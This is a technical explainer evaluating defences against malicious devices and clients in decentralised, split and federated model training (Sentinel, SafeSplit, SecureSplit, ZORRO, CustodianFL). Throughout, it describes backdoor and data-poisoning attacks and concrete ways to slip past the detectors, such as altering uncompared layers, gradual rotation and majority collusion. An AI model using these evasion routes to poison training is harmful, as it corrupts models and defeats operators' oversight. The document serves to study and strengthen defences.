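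The verifier compares each new signal with mₜ₋₁, the average from before the current step, so a device can't shift that average in the same step that the verifier tests its signal.

Averaging over time also makes the reference steadier. If honest signals vary independently around a common mean with standard deviation σ, the mean of eight of them has an error of about σ/√8, or 0.35σ. With β at 0.9, the moving average is about as accurate as a mean over 19 steps, since (1 + β)/(1 − β) = 19. Its error is σ/√(8 × 19), or about 0.08σ. But the true mean moves as the model learns, so averaging over a very large number of steps would leave the reference out of date.

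An honest device's output differs from the average even with a perfect reference, because averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text. Sentinel therefore treats some distance from the average as normal and looks for devices whose distance is unusual.

Sentinel needs a warm-up period with only honest devices to learn what is normal. In the main tests, this took the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps. During this period, the verifiers build the averages and record the distances but ban no devices. Starting the checks earlier led to more false positives, because the signals change quickly at the beginning of training.

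The team argues that a warm-up is realistic. In their example, the owner of a 40-layer model first trains it on 40 of their own machines, then lets the public add seven more pipelines. The owner's machines make up 12.5% of the resulting 320 devices and stay in the run, partly because volunteers may drop out at any time. But this warm-up would use only one device per stage, all belonging to the same owner. The recorded distances might not cover the variety of chips that joins later, so the detector would have to widen the range it treats as normal while strangers were already taking part.

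### Four distances

Sentinel calculates four distances between a device's signal x and the average m, each of which is sensitive to a different kind of change.

The mean absolute difference is the average gap between xᵢ and mᵢ across all positions, ignoring sign. It detects a modest shift that affects many numbers.

The normalised Euclidean distance is usually √Σ(xᵢ − mᵢ)² / √Σmᵢ². Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the distance rises sharply when a few numbers are far off. Dividing by the size of the average makes the result comparable between stages whose activations have different scales.

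The sign-flip ratio is the share of positions where x and m have opposite signs. It detects flipped signs even when the values are so small that flipping them barely affects the other distances.

The sliced Wasserstein distance compares the overall distribution of values, regardless of their positions. For two plain lists of numbers, the calculation sorts both and averages the gaps between numbers at the same rank. In real activations, each token has a list of 1,024 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 1,024-dimensional space. The sliced version projects these points onto random lines, makes the sorted comparison on each line and averages the results. It detects changes in the general shape of the data, such as added noise that spreads the values out.

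An invented example with only four numbers shows why one distance isn't enough. Let the average be (4, −2, 1, −1):

| Signal | Mean absolute difference | Normalised Euclidean | Sign-flip ratio | Wasserstein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest: 5, −1, 1, −2 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0% | 0.25 |
| One number far too large: 9, −1, 1, −2 | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0% | 1.25 |
| Two signs flipped: 5, −1, −1, 2 | 1.75 | 0.83 | 50% | 0.75 |
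| Honest numbers in the wrong order: 1, −2, 5, −1 | 1.75 | 1.07 | 0% | 0.25 |

The mean absolute difference is the same for all three altered signals. Only the sign-flip ratio distinguishes the signal with flipped signs from the other two. The Wasserstein distance is the same for the reordered signal as for the honest one.

### The threshold rule

For each distance, the verifier keeps a record of recent values, covering the past 100 steps in the main tests. It finds their median and their interquartile range, the width of the band that contains the middle half of the values. It then flags a device if

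|deviation − median| ≥ k × interquartile range,

where the deviation is the device's distance from the moving average and k is a multiplier. The rule works in both directions. A device whose signal is unusually close to the average gets a flag too, which makes sense because real outputs reflect their texts and so should never match the average closely.

If honest deviations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their interquartile range is 1.349σ. The starting value for activations in the main tests, k = 1.5, therefore puts the threshold 2.02σ from the median, and about 4.3% of honest signals fall beyond it. Lowering this false-alarm rate to 1% requires a threshold of 2.58σ, or a k of about 1.9.

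Sentinel sets its threshold at 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median. Box plots also use 1.5 interquartile ranges to mark outliers, but measure them from the first and third quartiles. The box-plot rule would flag only 0.7% of the same honest signals.

A flag on any one distance counts against the device, so testing several distances produces more false alarms than testing one. The following table shows the increase, assuming the tests are independent. The last column covers a whole training step, in which the verifiers test a device's activations and its gradients with four distances each.

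| k | One distance | Four distances | Eight tests in a step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 16% | 30% |
| 1.91 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 2.44 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 3.0 | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.04% |

In practice, an unusual signal tends to score high on several of the distances, so the true totals lie somewhere between the first column and the others.

Sentinel adjusts k from its starting value to meet a target false-alarm rate that the operator chooses. In the main tests, the target was 0.01% for each activation distance and 0.1% for each gradient distance. The verifier increases k in small steps if too many recorded deviations fall outside the current bounds, and reduces it if far fewer fall outside than the target allows.

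This adjustment has two weaknesses. First, with eight replicas, a record of 100 steps contains at most 800 deviations per distance. One deviation out of 800 is 0.125%, so the verifier can't measure a rate of 0.01%, and k will tend to settle at the most extreme recent value. Second, the record excludes flagged deviations. If some were false alarms, the record understates how much honest devices vary, and the verifier sets its bounds too tight.

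Sentinel also sets a minimum width for the bounds, which counteracts both problems. In the main tests, each bound differed from the median by at least 15% for activations and at least 5% for gradients. This minimum may matter more than k. Each distance summarises millions of numbers, so honest devices may get very similar values. Suppose their median for activations is 1.00 and their interquartile range is 0.02. With k at 1.5, the bounds would be 0.03 from the median, but the minimum moves them out to 0.15, or 7.5 interquartile ranges. Honest signals would almost never trigger a flag at that distance.

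If so, the detector's sensitivity depends mainly on a hand-picked number. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues tuned it in preliminary runs for each configuration, and for activations it ranged from 15% to 35% of the median. Someone training a different model would have to do similar trial runs.

### Keeping honest stages out of trouble

Because of the cascading effect, one compromised device at stage 5 could cause each of the eleven honest devices after it in its pipeline to receive a violation.

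Sentinel deals with this by labelling the affected pipeline. When the verifier after stage 5 flags the device, it marks that device's pipeline as tainted for the current step and notifies the later verifiers. They skip their tests on the pipeline's remaining devices and leave its activations out of their averages. They still pass the bad activations along, so every device keeps working at its usual pace and the attacker gets no sign that it was caught.

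In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the tainted pipeline's activation gradients with the moving average of the gradients at each stage, so the devices update their parameters with a typical gradient instead of one that came from corrupted activations. The verifiers also substitute averages when the bad signal is itself a gradient. If the stage 9 device sends a false gradient, for example, stages 8 to 1 of its pipeline receive averages, and the verifiers don't count violations against those stages.

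The labels help only when a verifier catches the error at the stage where it began. If the error crosses the threshold only at a later stage, Sentinel flags the honest device at that stage and has no procedure for tracing the error back to its source.

The substituted averages don't remove all the damage either. The update to a layer's parameters depends on the gradient multiplied by the layer's input. A stage after the bad device still has the bad input, so its update can be wrong even with an average gradient. The other seven replicas dilute the error when the stage averages its updates.

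Substituting zeros would cancel the bad input completely. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues avoid zeros in their fixed pipelines because the affected pipeline would then learn nothing from that step. But when they adapted Sentinel to SWARM, they switched to zeros because they found that zeros made training more stable. They don't explain why, but the leftover effect of bad inputs is a possible reason.

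Sentinel also allows for sudden shifts in the normal range of activations during training, which can make many honest replicas look abnormal at once. If a verifier flags more than half of the remaining devices at a stage, it treats this as a shift in the normal range, clears the taint labels and includes all the signals in the average. This is reasonable only if most devices at the stage are honest. If attackers controlled more than half of them and acted together, the verifier would treat the attack as an ordinary shift and use the corrupted signals to set the new normal range.

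The published pseudocode adds a violation to each flagged device's record, and may ban the device, before it checks whether more than half were flagged. Clearing the labels doesn't undo either action. If Sentinel really worked this way, a natural shift that lasted five steps could get a majority of the honest devices at a stage banned.

### From violations to a ban

Sentinel bans a device at its fifth mild violation or its first severe one, and removes one violation from the device's count after 100 consecutive clean steps. The pseudocode is imprecise here too. It counts a violation as severe when the deviation is much larger than k interquartile ranges, without first subtracting the median. In the example above, where the median was 1.00 and k interquartile ranges came to 0.03, an ordinary device would meet that condition. This is probably an error in the write-up, since most bans in the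 experiments took about six steps.

Whether the counter protects an honest device depends on how quickly violations accrue and how quickly they go away. Let p be the chance of a false alarm at each step, independent of the others. The chance of 100 clean steps in a row is

a = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰,

and the average number of violations that a device could have forgiven between one false alarm and the next is r = a/(1 − a). The two processes balance when r = 1, which means a = ½ and p = 1 − 2^(−1/100), or about 0.7%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a is 0.37 and r is 0.58. A device then picks up a violation every 100 steps on average and has only 0.58 of one forgiven in the same time, so its record tends to grow until it is banned.

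The average number of false alarms before a ban works out at 5 + 4r + 3r² + 2r³ + r⁴, and dividing this by p gives the average number of steps:

| False-alarm rate per step | Violations forgiven per new one (r) | Average steps until an honest device is banned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 million |
| 0.2% | 4.5 | 340,000 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 6,200 |
| 0.69% | 1.0 | 2,200 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 880 |
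| 2% | 0.15 | 280 |

These figures are calculated from the rules in Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues' pseudocode, and the paper doesn't report them. One of those rules could also mean that once a device has been clean for 100 steps, every further clean step removes another violation. Even under this more lenient reading, at a 1% rate the average honest device would last only about 1,500 steps, compared with the 4,000 steps with checks in the main tests.

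In the table, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% cuts the expected time to a wrongful ban from 10 million steps to under 1,000. The relevant rate is the combined rate for all eight tests. If the tests were independent and each had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the combined rate would be 0.8%, just above the break-even point.

These figures also suggest that Sentinel's actual false-alarm rates were much lower than its targets. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the target was 5% for each gradient distance. At that rate, an honest device would last about 100 steps, yet the team reports perfect precision for that model in a run without attackers. The minimum width of the bounds could explain the difference.

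### Verifiers that share their records

In the fixed arrangement, each device always sends its output to the same device in the next stage. SWARM instead routes each small batch to whichever device is free, which keeps fast machines busy. A trainer node takes a batch through all the stages, so it receives output from only one device per stage at a time, not from all the replicas.

Each trainer builds its own moving averages from the devices it happens to use. Under the same assumptions as before, a trainer's activation average has an error of about 0.23σ, compared with 0.08σ when a verifier averages eight replicas at every step. The 32 trainers in the team's test synchronised their averages once, at the end of the warm-up, and then updated them separately.

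The trainers share their violation counts through a table that all of them can read and update. Otherwise an attacker could commit several violations with each trainer before any trainer's count reached the limit. But sharing the counts makes false alarms add up faster. In the SWARM test, a training step used 512 texts in batches of four, so each of a stage's eight devices handled about 16 batches per step. If the trainers checked every batch and had a 1% false-alarm rate on each, an honest device would have a 15% chance of at least one violation in each training step.

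Random routing also lets an undetected attacker affect more devices. In a fixed pipeline, it contaminates only the devices in its own pipeline, but in SWARM its outputs can reach any device in the next stage and enter every trainer's averages. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that the trainers could then treat the attacker's outputs as normal and flag all the honest devices at that stage. They leave this problem to future work.

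SWARM can also compress the signals so that slow connections can handle them. Sentinel then checks the compressed numbers directly, leaving out the last number for each token because it identifies the token and so varies with the text. The compression used in the team's tests left a trainer with about 25 times fewer numbers to compare.

### How much harm an undetected attacker can do

Every threshold lets some tampering through. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues offer a convergence theorem to show that such tampering does limited harm. The theorem assumes that a share γ < 1/2 of the devices at a stage is malicious and that each changes its output by at most Δ.

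The argument has four steps. First, the malicious devices can move the stage's average by at most γΔ, because the honest devices dilute their effect. Second, if a distance can change at most K times as fast as its inputs, the tampering raises a device's deviation by at most K(1 + γ)Δ. A change therefore stays below a threshold τ if

Δ ≤ τ / (K(1 + γ)).

Third, such a change alters the stage's parameter update by at most

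ζ = γ·G·τ / (K(1 + γ)),

where G measures how much the rest of the model can amplify it. The last step is a bound on the training as a whole. With F for the loss, F₀ for its starting value and F* for a value it can't go below, the average squared size of the gradient over T steps satisfies

average of ‖∇F‖² ≤ (F₀ − F*)/(αT) + (C₂ζ² + Dσ²)/α.

Here σ² measures the ordinary randomness of training, and α, C₂ and D are constants that depend on the training settings. The first term shrinks as training goes on but the second doesn't, so training ends up near, but not exactly at, a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the loss. Lowering the threshold τ brings it closer, because halving τ halves ζ and cuts the attackers' contribution to the bound to a quarter.

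This argument has a gap. The second step shows that small changes go unnoticed, but the argument requires the reverse, that unnoticed changes are small, because the theorem limits the damage only from small changes. A false output can be very different from the true one even when both are about equally far from the moving average, just as two points on opposite sides of a circle are far from each other but equally far from its centre.

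The theorem's assumptions also differ from the system the team tested. The theorem assumes a fixed threshold and a simple training method, momentum SGD, while the experiments used adaptive thresholds and a more elaborate method, AdamW. The sign-flip ratio, one of the four distances, also violates an assumption. It can jump when a number moves from just above zero to just below it, so no constant K limits how fast it changes.

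The amplification factor G may be very large. If each later stage could enlarge a change by 50%, a change at stage 5 could grow about 86-fold by stage 16 (1.5¹¹ ≈ 86). The formula implies that early stages need stricter thresholds, which the team suggests but leaves for future work.

Even a perfect version of the theorem would not rule out a backdoor, because the theorem concerns the size of the gradient, and a model close to a stationary point can still contain hidden behaviour. Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor barely changed the loss on ordinary text. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that Sentinel doesn't address, and intend it to counter attackers who want to disrupt training.

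### How many replicas the honest majority needs

The theorem requires an honest majority at every stage. The team's lemma on random assignment can guarantee one only if the number of replicas per stage is greater than 2·ln(p/ε), where p is the number of stages and ε the allowed chance of failure. For 16 stages and an allowed failure chance of 5%, 2·ln(320) is 11.5, so the lemma needs at least 12 replicas per stage, more than the 8 in the main tests. Above 12, the guarantee improves slowly:

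| Replicas per stage | Devices in total | Malicious devices the lemma allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 128 | no guarantee |
| 12 | 192 | 1 |
| 16 | 256 | 19 (7%) |
| 32 | 512 | 102 (20%) |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 7,140 (45%) |

The lemma uses a general inequality that overstates the risk for small groups. Counting the possible assignments directly gives a lower estimate. If 128 devices are assigned at random to 16 stages of 8, about 12 can be malicious before the chance that some stage loses its honest majority exceeds 5%. That is 9% of the devices, well below the malicious shares in the team's tests.

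## Split learning: a server judging shards it cannot see

Sentinel compares each device with others that hold the same shard. In split learning, the server has less information because it doesn't hold the client's parameters. For each training example, it receives only the activations from the client's layers, often called an embedding.

How the clients divide the data affects what a detector can compare. Shabbir and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, clients such as hospitals keep similar records on different patients. In the second, clients such as a bank and an online shop hold different facts about the same customers, and they usually work at the same time. Each client sends an embedding of its facts about a customer, and the server joins the embeddings and compares the model's prediction with a label that only the server has.

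Clients with different patients often use the U-shaped form and take turns training. Each client trains for a while, then passes its first layers (the head) and last layers (the tail) to the next client, which continues from there. The server keeps the middle layers (the backbone). Because the clients hold the labels and compute the loss, a hostile client can train the model towards any answer it likes.

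### Why a poisoned shard is hard to recognise

An honest client can look anomalous because its data are unusual. A children's hospital and a cancer clinic would push a shared model in different directions, and the server can't inspect their records to find out why.

Comparing clients is harder still because they train in turn. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) points out that each client starts from the model the previous client left, so two clients with identical data would still end up with different parameters. A poisoned turn also contaminates the turns after it. If the server waited until the end of a round to look for outliers, as a federated aggregator can, it would have to throw away the work of every client that followed the attacker.

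A backdoor is hard to detect from ordinary accuracy here too. In tests by Rieger and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a cleanly trained model classified 69.3% of test images correctly. When two of ten clients planted a backdoor, accuracy was 66.6%, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for every image that contained the trigger.

### SafeSplit: inspecting the server's own layers

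Rieger and colleagues describe SafeSplit as the first defence against such clients in U-shaped split learning. It examines the backbone, the only part of the model that the server holds. With ten clients, the server stores the last ten versions of the backbone and compares them after every turn.

One comparison uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves, from broad patterns to fine detail. The server applies it to the change each client made and keeps only the broad, low-frequency part. Early in training, networks mostly change in their low frequencies. A backdoor contradicts what honest clients have taught the model, so planting one should require a large low-frequency change. The other comparison uses angles between versions of the backbone to find abrupt changes of direction.

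On each measure, the server scores the ten versions by how far they are from their nearest neighbours. It accepts the newest version only if its score is among the six lowest on both measures. Otherwise the server returns to the most recent version that passes, and the next client continues from that one. The method relies on an honest majority of clients. SafeSplit doesn't ban clients, so a client whose work the server skips can take part again in the next round.

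In tests with two hostile clients out of ten, SafeSplit cut the backdoor's success rate from 30–100%, depending on the dataset and trigger, to at most 3.4%. False alarms are a bigger concern. Only six of the ten stored versions can pass each measure, so at least four fail even when all ten clients are honest. If the newest version is as likely to fail as any other, the server undoes at least 40% of honest turns, and 64% if the two measures are independent.

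Rieger and colleagues don't give this rate in their main results, but they trained a model with SafeSplit and no attackers. It reached 66.6% accuracy after 50 rounds, compared with 69.3% without SafeSplit. They call this drop insignificant, though it is as large as the drop in the attacked model above.

### SecureSplit: filtering the embeddings

*SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where clients hold different facts about the same examples. The server joins the clients' embeddings into one list per example, looks for examples that seem out of place, and trains only on the rest.

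A poisoned embedding may differ only slightly from a clean one, and the difference can get lost among hundreds of numbers. The server therefore compresses each embedding to two numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then expands those two numbers into a longer list of their products and powers, which can widen small gaps. For example, squaring 2 and 3 widens the gap between them from 1 to 5.

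To check whether this helps, Dou and colleagues took 100 pairs of clean embeddings and 100 pairs of one clean and one poisoned embedding. They divided the average distance in the mixed pairs by that in the clean pairs. For all five attacks they tried, the ratio rose after the compression and much further after the expansion.

Compressing with principal component analysis, a more common method, raised one attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 6% to 25%.

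#### The radius

After the transformation, the server takes the median of each coordinate, which gives a central point Λ. It finds the smallest radius R around Λ that contains at least half of the embeddings. Keeping only those would discard nearly half of the clean data, so the server enlarges the radius to

R′ = (1 + 1/(α + σ))·R,

where σ is the variance of the transformed embeddings and α is a constant, set to 1.5. It keeps every embedding within R′ of Λ. Poisoned embeddings tend to increase the variance, so the server enlarges the radius less when it has more reason for suspicion.

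R′ is 1.67 times R when the variance is almost zero, 1.4 times R when it is 1, and only 1.01 times R when it is 100. This dependence on scale is a weakness because doubling every transformed number would double R and quadruple the variance, so the server would discard more examples even though their relative positions hadn't changed.

#### Which majority

SecureSplit assumes that most training examples are clean, not that most clients are honest. Every joined embedding contains a part from every client, so one hostile client out of four could alter all the examples. The filter could still work with a majority of hostile clients if they altered only a few examples.

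Dou and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will poison only a small share of the examples, because poisoning more would distort the embeddings or hurt accuracy. That is reasonable for a backdoor, but a saboteur who doesn't mind being noticed could poison most of the examples and move the median.

#### Results

In the main tests, one of the four clients was hostile and 1% of the embeddings were poisoned. The table covers five attacks on four image datasets. In one attack, designed against SecureSplit, the attacker knows the filter and makes the strongest changes it allows. Trimmed mean and Multi-Krum are outlier methods from federated learning, and VFLIP is an earlier defence for split learning.

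| Defence | Attack success, all tests | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43–94% | 80–84% |
| Trimmed mean | 40–90% | 74–83% |
| Multi-Krum | 33–65% | 64–77% |
| VFLIP | 7–32% | 73–76% |
| SecureSplit | 2–9% | 83–87% |

Dou and colleagues varied the share of poisoned embeddings from 0.5% to 10%, and attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed below 10%. With three hostile clients out of eight, the attack designed against SecureSplit succeeded 14% of the time, and the other four attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time.

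These figures measure whether the backdoor worked, not whether the filter caught the poisoned examples. An attacker who makes its changes small enough to pass the filter may get all of them through and still fail, because such small changes have little effect on what the model learns. The operator still benefits when the backdoor fails, but that doesn't help identify the hostile client. SecureSplit discards examples without identifying which client tampered with them. To flag a device, the operator would have to examine each client's part of the embedding separately.

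#### Clean data thrown away

Dou and colleagues criticise VFLIP for misclassifying too many clean embeddings but don't report how many SecureSplit discards. A rough calculation suggests the number could be large. If clean embeddings followed a two-dimensional bell curve, the share lying beyond c times the median distance would be 2^(−c²). The filter would then discard about 15% of the clean data at the largest possible enlargement, c = 1.67, and 26% at c = 1.4.

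In a batch of 5,000 embeddings, the size used in the tests, 50 are poisoned. Even if the filter caught all 50, discarding 15% of the clean ones would add about 720 false alarms, so precision would be about 6%. The actual precision could be very different, because real embeddings form clusters rather than a bell curve and the expansion also changes the distances.

Good accuracy doesn't show that a filter discards little data. One simplified version of Dou and colleagues' method was only three to six percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the full method. This appears to be the version that keeps only the nearest half of the transformed embeddings and discards the rest.

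#### The two server-side methods compared

Dou and colleagues also adapted SecureSplit to the U-shaped form and compared it with SafeSplit, with two hostile clients out of ten. Attacks succeeded 4% to 8% of the time against SecureSplit and 15% to 32% against SafeSplit. On CIFAR-10, attacks on SafeSplit succeeded 32% of the time, whereas Rieger and colleagues had measured 0.3% or less. Dou and colleagues say they followed the original configuration and don't explain the gap. Researchers may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own, and the original team may have picked settings that suited it. An independent test would be useful.

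### ZORRO: clients that test themselves

SafeSplit checks only the backbone, because clients don't want to show the head and tail to the server. In *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025), the clients check those parts themselves. A hostile client could lie about the result, so each client must also supply a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the test correctly. Like FlashProve's proofs, this one keeps the parameters secret, but it covers only the test and not a model's reply.

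#### The test

Each client receives three earlier versions of the head and tail from the client before it, along with the change that produced each version and a pointer to the version it should train from. It trains a fourth version. It then arranges the numbers in each of the four changes in a square grid and applies the discrete cosine transform. The score is

s = Σ |X(u, v)| over all u + v < n/2,

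where X(u, v) is the strength of the wave with vertical frequency u and horizontal frequency v, and n is the width of the grid. It is simply the total size of the low-frequency change.

The client multiplies the newest version's score by a constant β, set to 0.7, and divides the oldest version's score by β. It then drops the version with the highest score and points the next client to the one with the lowest. The weighting favours recent work because training would otherwise stall.

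Suppose the three earlier versions all score 10. If a new version scores 13, its adjusted score is 9.1, so the next client trains from it. If it scores 17, its adjusted score is 11.9, so the next client trains from an older version. The client still drops the oldest version, because 10 divided by 0.7 is 14.3, which is higher than 11.9. The client drops the new version instead only if it scores more than 20.4.

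The next table gives these limits for three values of β, as multiples of the earlier score, again assuming equal earlier scores. The other columns give the results Sheybani and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with two hostile clients out of ten.

| β | Next client trains from the new version below | Client drops the new version above | Poisoned version removed | Newest honest version passed over | Backdoor success | Accuracy |
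| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 54.3% | 3.1% | 34.9% | 73.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 94.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 73.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 89.7% | 0% | 23.6% |

The fourth column gives the share of turns in which the client dropped a poisoned version, counting only turns when the list contained one. The fifth gives the share of turns in which the next client doesn't get the newest honest version, which is the closest figure to a false-alarm rate.

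At β = 1 the clients always drop the highest-scoring version, so the list fills up with the lowest-scoring versions seen so far. A new version then has to score even lower to replace one of them, and the model hardly learns. Clustering the versions with k-means, a standard method that Sheybani and colleagues tried for comparison, had a similar result. It removed every poisoned version but passed over the newest honest one 88% of the time, and accuracy fell to 52%.

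#### How well it detects

With β at 0.7, the results varied a good deal between datasets:

| Dataset | Poisoned version removed | Newest honest version passed over | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, ZORRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 8.0% | 93.3% | 4.5% |
| MNIST (digits) | 100% | 3.8% | 100% | 37.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 58.8% | 6.6% | 100% | 1.4% |
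| Forest Cover Type (tabular) | 95.0% | 14.4% | 87.4% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 15.8% | 99.98% | 0.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 94.1% | 10.2% | 99.96% | 0.1% |

CIFAR-10 appears in both tables with different numbers. Sheybani and colleagues used two servers whose software produced different random choices. Under the same settings, the removal rate was 86% on one server and 95% on the other. Each figure is an average of three runs, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

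On the clothing images, the clients often failed to drop the poisoned version, yet the backdoor almost never worked. The gap between the two limits could explain this, because a poisoned version that scores 1.43 to 2.04 times as high as the others stays on the list, but no client trains from it.

The MNIST results show the reverse, and are an exception to the paper's headline claim that ZORRO reduces attack success to below 6%. The clients removed every poisoned version, but in one of the three runs the backdoor still seemed to work on all images. Sheybani and colleagues attribute this to coincidence. To test this explanation, they trained three models with no attackers. Each model gave the same answer for every digit that carried the trigger, a white rectangle in a corner that is black in ordinary MNIST images, but the answer varied between models. With ten digits, one of three runs would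 match the attacker's target by chance about a quarter of the time, so the explanation is plausible.

An operator would have noticed some of the attacks in these tests without any detector. With no defence, accuracy fell from 99% to 68% on MNIST and from nearly 100% to 45% on the forest data. By default the hostile clients poisoned 75% of their data, which may also have made their changes large and easy to spot. The removal rate on CIFAR-10 was 88% when they poisoned only 25% and 85% when they trained in smaller steps, but the backdoor still succeeded less than 4% of the time.

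#### No majority, but a clean start

ZORRO doesn't need an honest majority, because it scores each change by its size instead of by its distance from what most clients did. However, at least one version on the list must be clean. Sheybani and colleagues argue that once the list has a clean version, it will keep one, because each turn adds one version and removes one. If the added version is poisoned and the client removes it, the clean version survives.

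The argument depends on a poisoned version always getting the highest score. In the measurements it often didn't, and dividing the oldest version's score by β makes it more likely that an old but clean version is removed instead. Several hostile clients in a row could, in principle, push the clean versions off a list of three. A longer list makes this less likely but slows training. With 40 versions on the list, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59%.

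The method also needs a clean version to start from. In most of the tests, this was a model that had already gone through three rounds of honest training, much like Sentinel's warm-up. Alternatively, every client can train once from the same random starting point, and the last client then picks the result with the lowest score. This worked in tests where the hostile clients went first.

#### The price of the proof

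The cosine transform would take most of the computation in the proof. For a million parameters, the grid is 1,000 by 1,000, and the transform D = C·M·Cᵀ takes two matrix multiplications, or about two billion multiplications of single numbers. Instead of repeating the transform inside the proof, the client shows that D·r = C·(M·(Cᵀ·r)) for a random list of numbers r that the verifier chooses. This takes about four million multiplications. A wrong D could pass one check by luck but is very unlikely to pass many. Sheybani and colleagues found the shortcut to be about 100 times faster.

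The server and the next client both check the proof, so a hostile client can't falsely reject an honest one. They also check that the parameters match the fingerprints each client gave the server earlier. A failed proof therefore identifies the client responsible, which gives the operator much better grounds for a ban than an unusual score does.

The protocol adds less than 10 seconds per turn for a million client-side parameters, and traffic stays below 200 megabytes even for ten million. In the tests, the proof needed at most 943 megabytes of memory, about as much as the training took on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. However, the team timed the proofs on a large server, so a phone could take much longer. Because clients take turns, 1,000 clients at 10 seconds each would add almost three hours to every round.

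The clients in these tests held between about 4,000 and 420,000 parameters. A language model would need far more. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers per token, the table that turns text into numbers has 65 million parameters, before counting the first layer.

The proof guarantees the score but not the training, so a client can poison its data, report its score truthfully and still pass if the score is low. The test also covers only the head and tail, which hold 0.13% of the parameters in the network used for CIFAR-10. Sheybani and colleagues suggest combining ZORRO with a check on the server, which would cover the backbone as well.

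### What each check reveals, and to whom

SecureSplit needs nothing extra from the clients, because the server already receives the embeddings, but it requires trust in the server, which alone decides what to discard. In ZORRO, the server receives fingerprints and two of the scores, but no parameters from the head or tail. Other clients receive more, because each version is passed along with the list until someone drops it. Several later clients may therefore receive the layers that one client trained on its private data. A short list limits this exposure, which is another reason Sheybani and colleagues chose a length of three.

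### The honest client with unusual data

An unusual client loses its influence under ZORRO without being banned. For example, nine hospitals might produce changes that score about 10, while a tenth, which treats a rare disease, produces changes that score 15. The discount for the newest version lowers the tenth hospital's score to 10.5, which is still above the others, so the next hospital trains from an older version. One turn later, the tenth hospital's version is no longer the newest and loses its discount, so it is even less likely to be chosen. The hospital's data will probably be just as unusual in the next round, so the same thing will happen again.

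An average false-alarm rate can hide how unevenly false alarms are spread across clients. With ten honest clients, a rate of 10% could mean that each client loses one turn in ten, or that one client loses all of its turns.

Sheybani and colleagues tested uneven data by giving each client a main class and drawing part of its images only from that class. When 60% of each client's images came from its main class, accuracy with ZORRO was 36.21%, compared with 36.24% for an ideal defence that knows which clients are hostile. The uneven data made training much harder, but ZORRO reduced accuracy very little further. However, every client's data were uneven to the same degree, so no honest client stood out from the others.

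SecureSplit discards unusual examples rather than unusual clients. If a patient's record lies far from the median, the server drops it, even if every client handled it honestly. The four image sets in the tests each have ten classes of roughly equal size, so the tests provide little evidence about rare cases. A medical model could lose most of its examples of a rare disease and still score well on the average patient.

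A more informative test would be to give one honest client a class that no other client has, then measure accuracy on that class with and without the detector. Neither Dou and colleagues nor Sheybani and colleagues report such a test.

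## CustodianFL: an aggregator comparing whole-model updates

In federated learning, unlike in a single pipeline, the aggregator can compare devices directly because each one sends its own version of the same full model. CustodianFL is a detector that uses these comparisons. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) first described the method, and the paper's 2026 version, written for a workshop at the computer security conference NDSS, introduced the name.

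CustodianFL first runs a lightweight check and looks for the source only if it finds something odd. Its premise is that attacks are rare, while most defences interfere in every round. For example, m-Krum scores each model by its distance to its nearest neighbours and averages only the m models with the best scores. With ten devices and m set to 5, it discards five models per round, even when all ten devices are honest.

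### The check between rounds

For each device's new model w, the server calculates the cosine similarity with a reference model r:

S(w, r) = (w · r) / (‖w‖ ‖r‖).

The server measures how similar each device's model is to two references, the global model from the previous round and the model that the same device sent in that round. If any similarity is below a threshold γ, the server starts the second stage, in which it examines all the devices. It removes no devices before this stage. The first round has no references, so the server goes straight to the second stage.

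To save work, the server compares only the second-to-last layer. In Han and colleagues' default image network, that layer has 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters. An attacker who knew which layer the server compares could tamper with only the others.

Cosine similarity is also a coarse measure when applied to whole models. Suppose an attacker adds a change at right angles to the reference, with a length c times that of the reference. The similarity is then 1/√(1 + c²), which gives these limits:

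| Threshold γ | Angle between model and reference | Largest such change that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60° | 173% of the reference |
| 0.6 | 53° | 133% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 102% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 75% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 48% |

Even at 0.9, a backdoor that needs a change of less than about half the layer's size can get through. An attacker could also multiply every parameter by ten. This doesn't change the direction, so the similarity with the original is 1 and the second stage never runs. That stage measures distance and would easily catch this model.

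A patient attacker could turn its model by 10° per round. The model's similarity to its own previous version would stay at 0.98 each round, although after nine rounds it would be at right angles to where it started. Comparing it with the global model helps catch this. If the global model hasn't turned the same way, the angle between the two passes 60° in the seventh round, and the check triggers at a threshold of 0.5.

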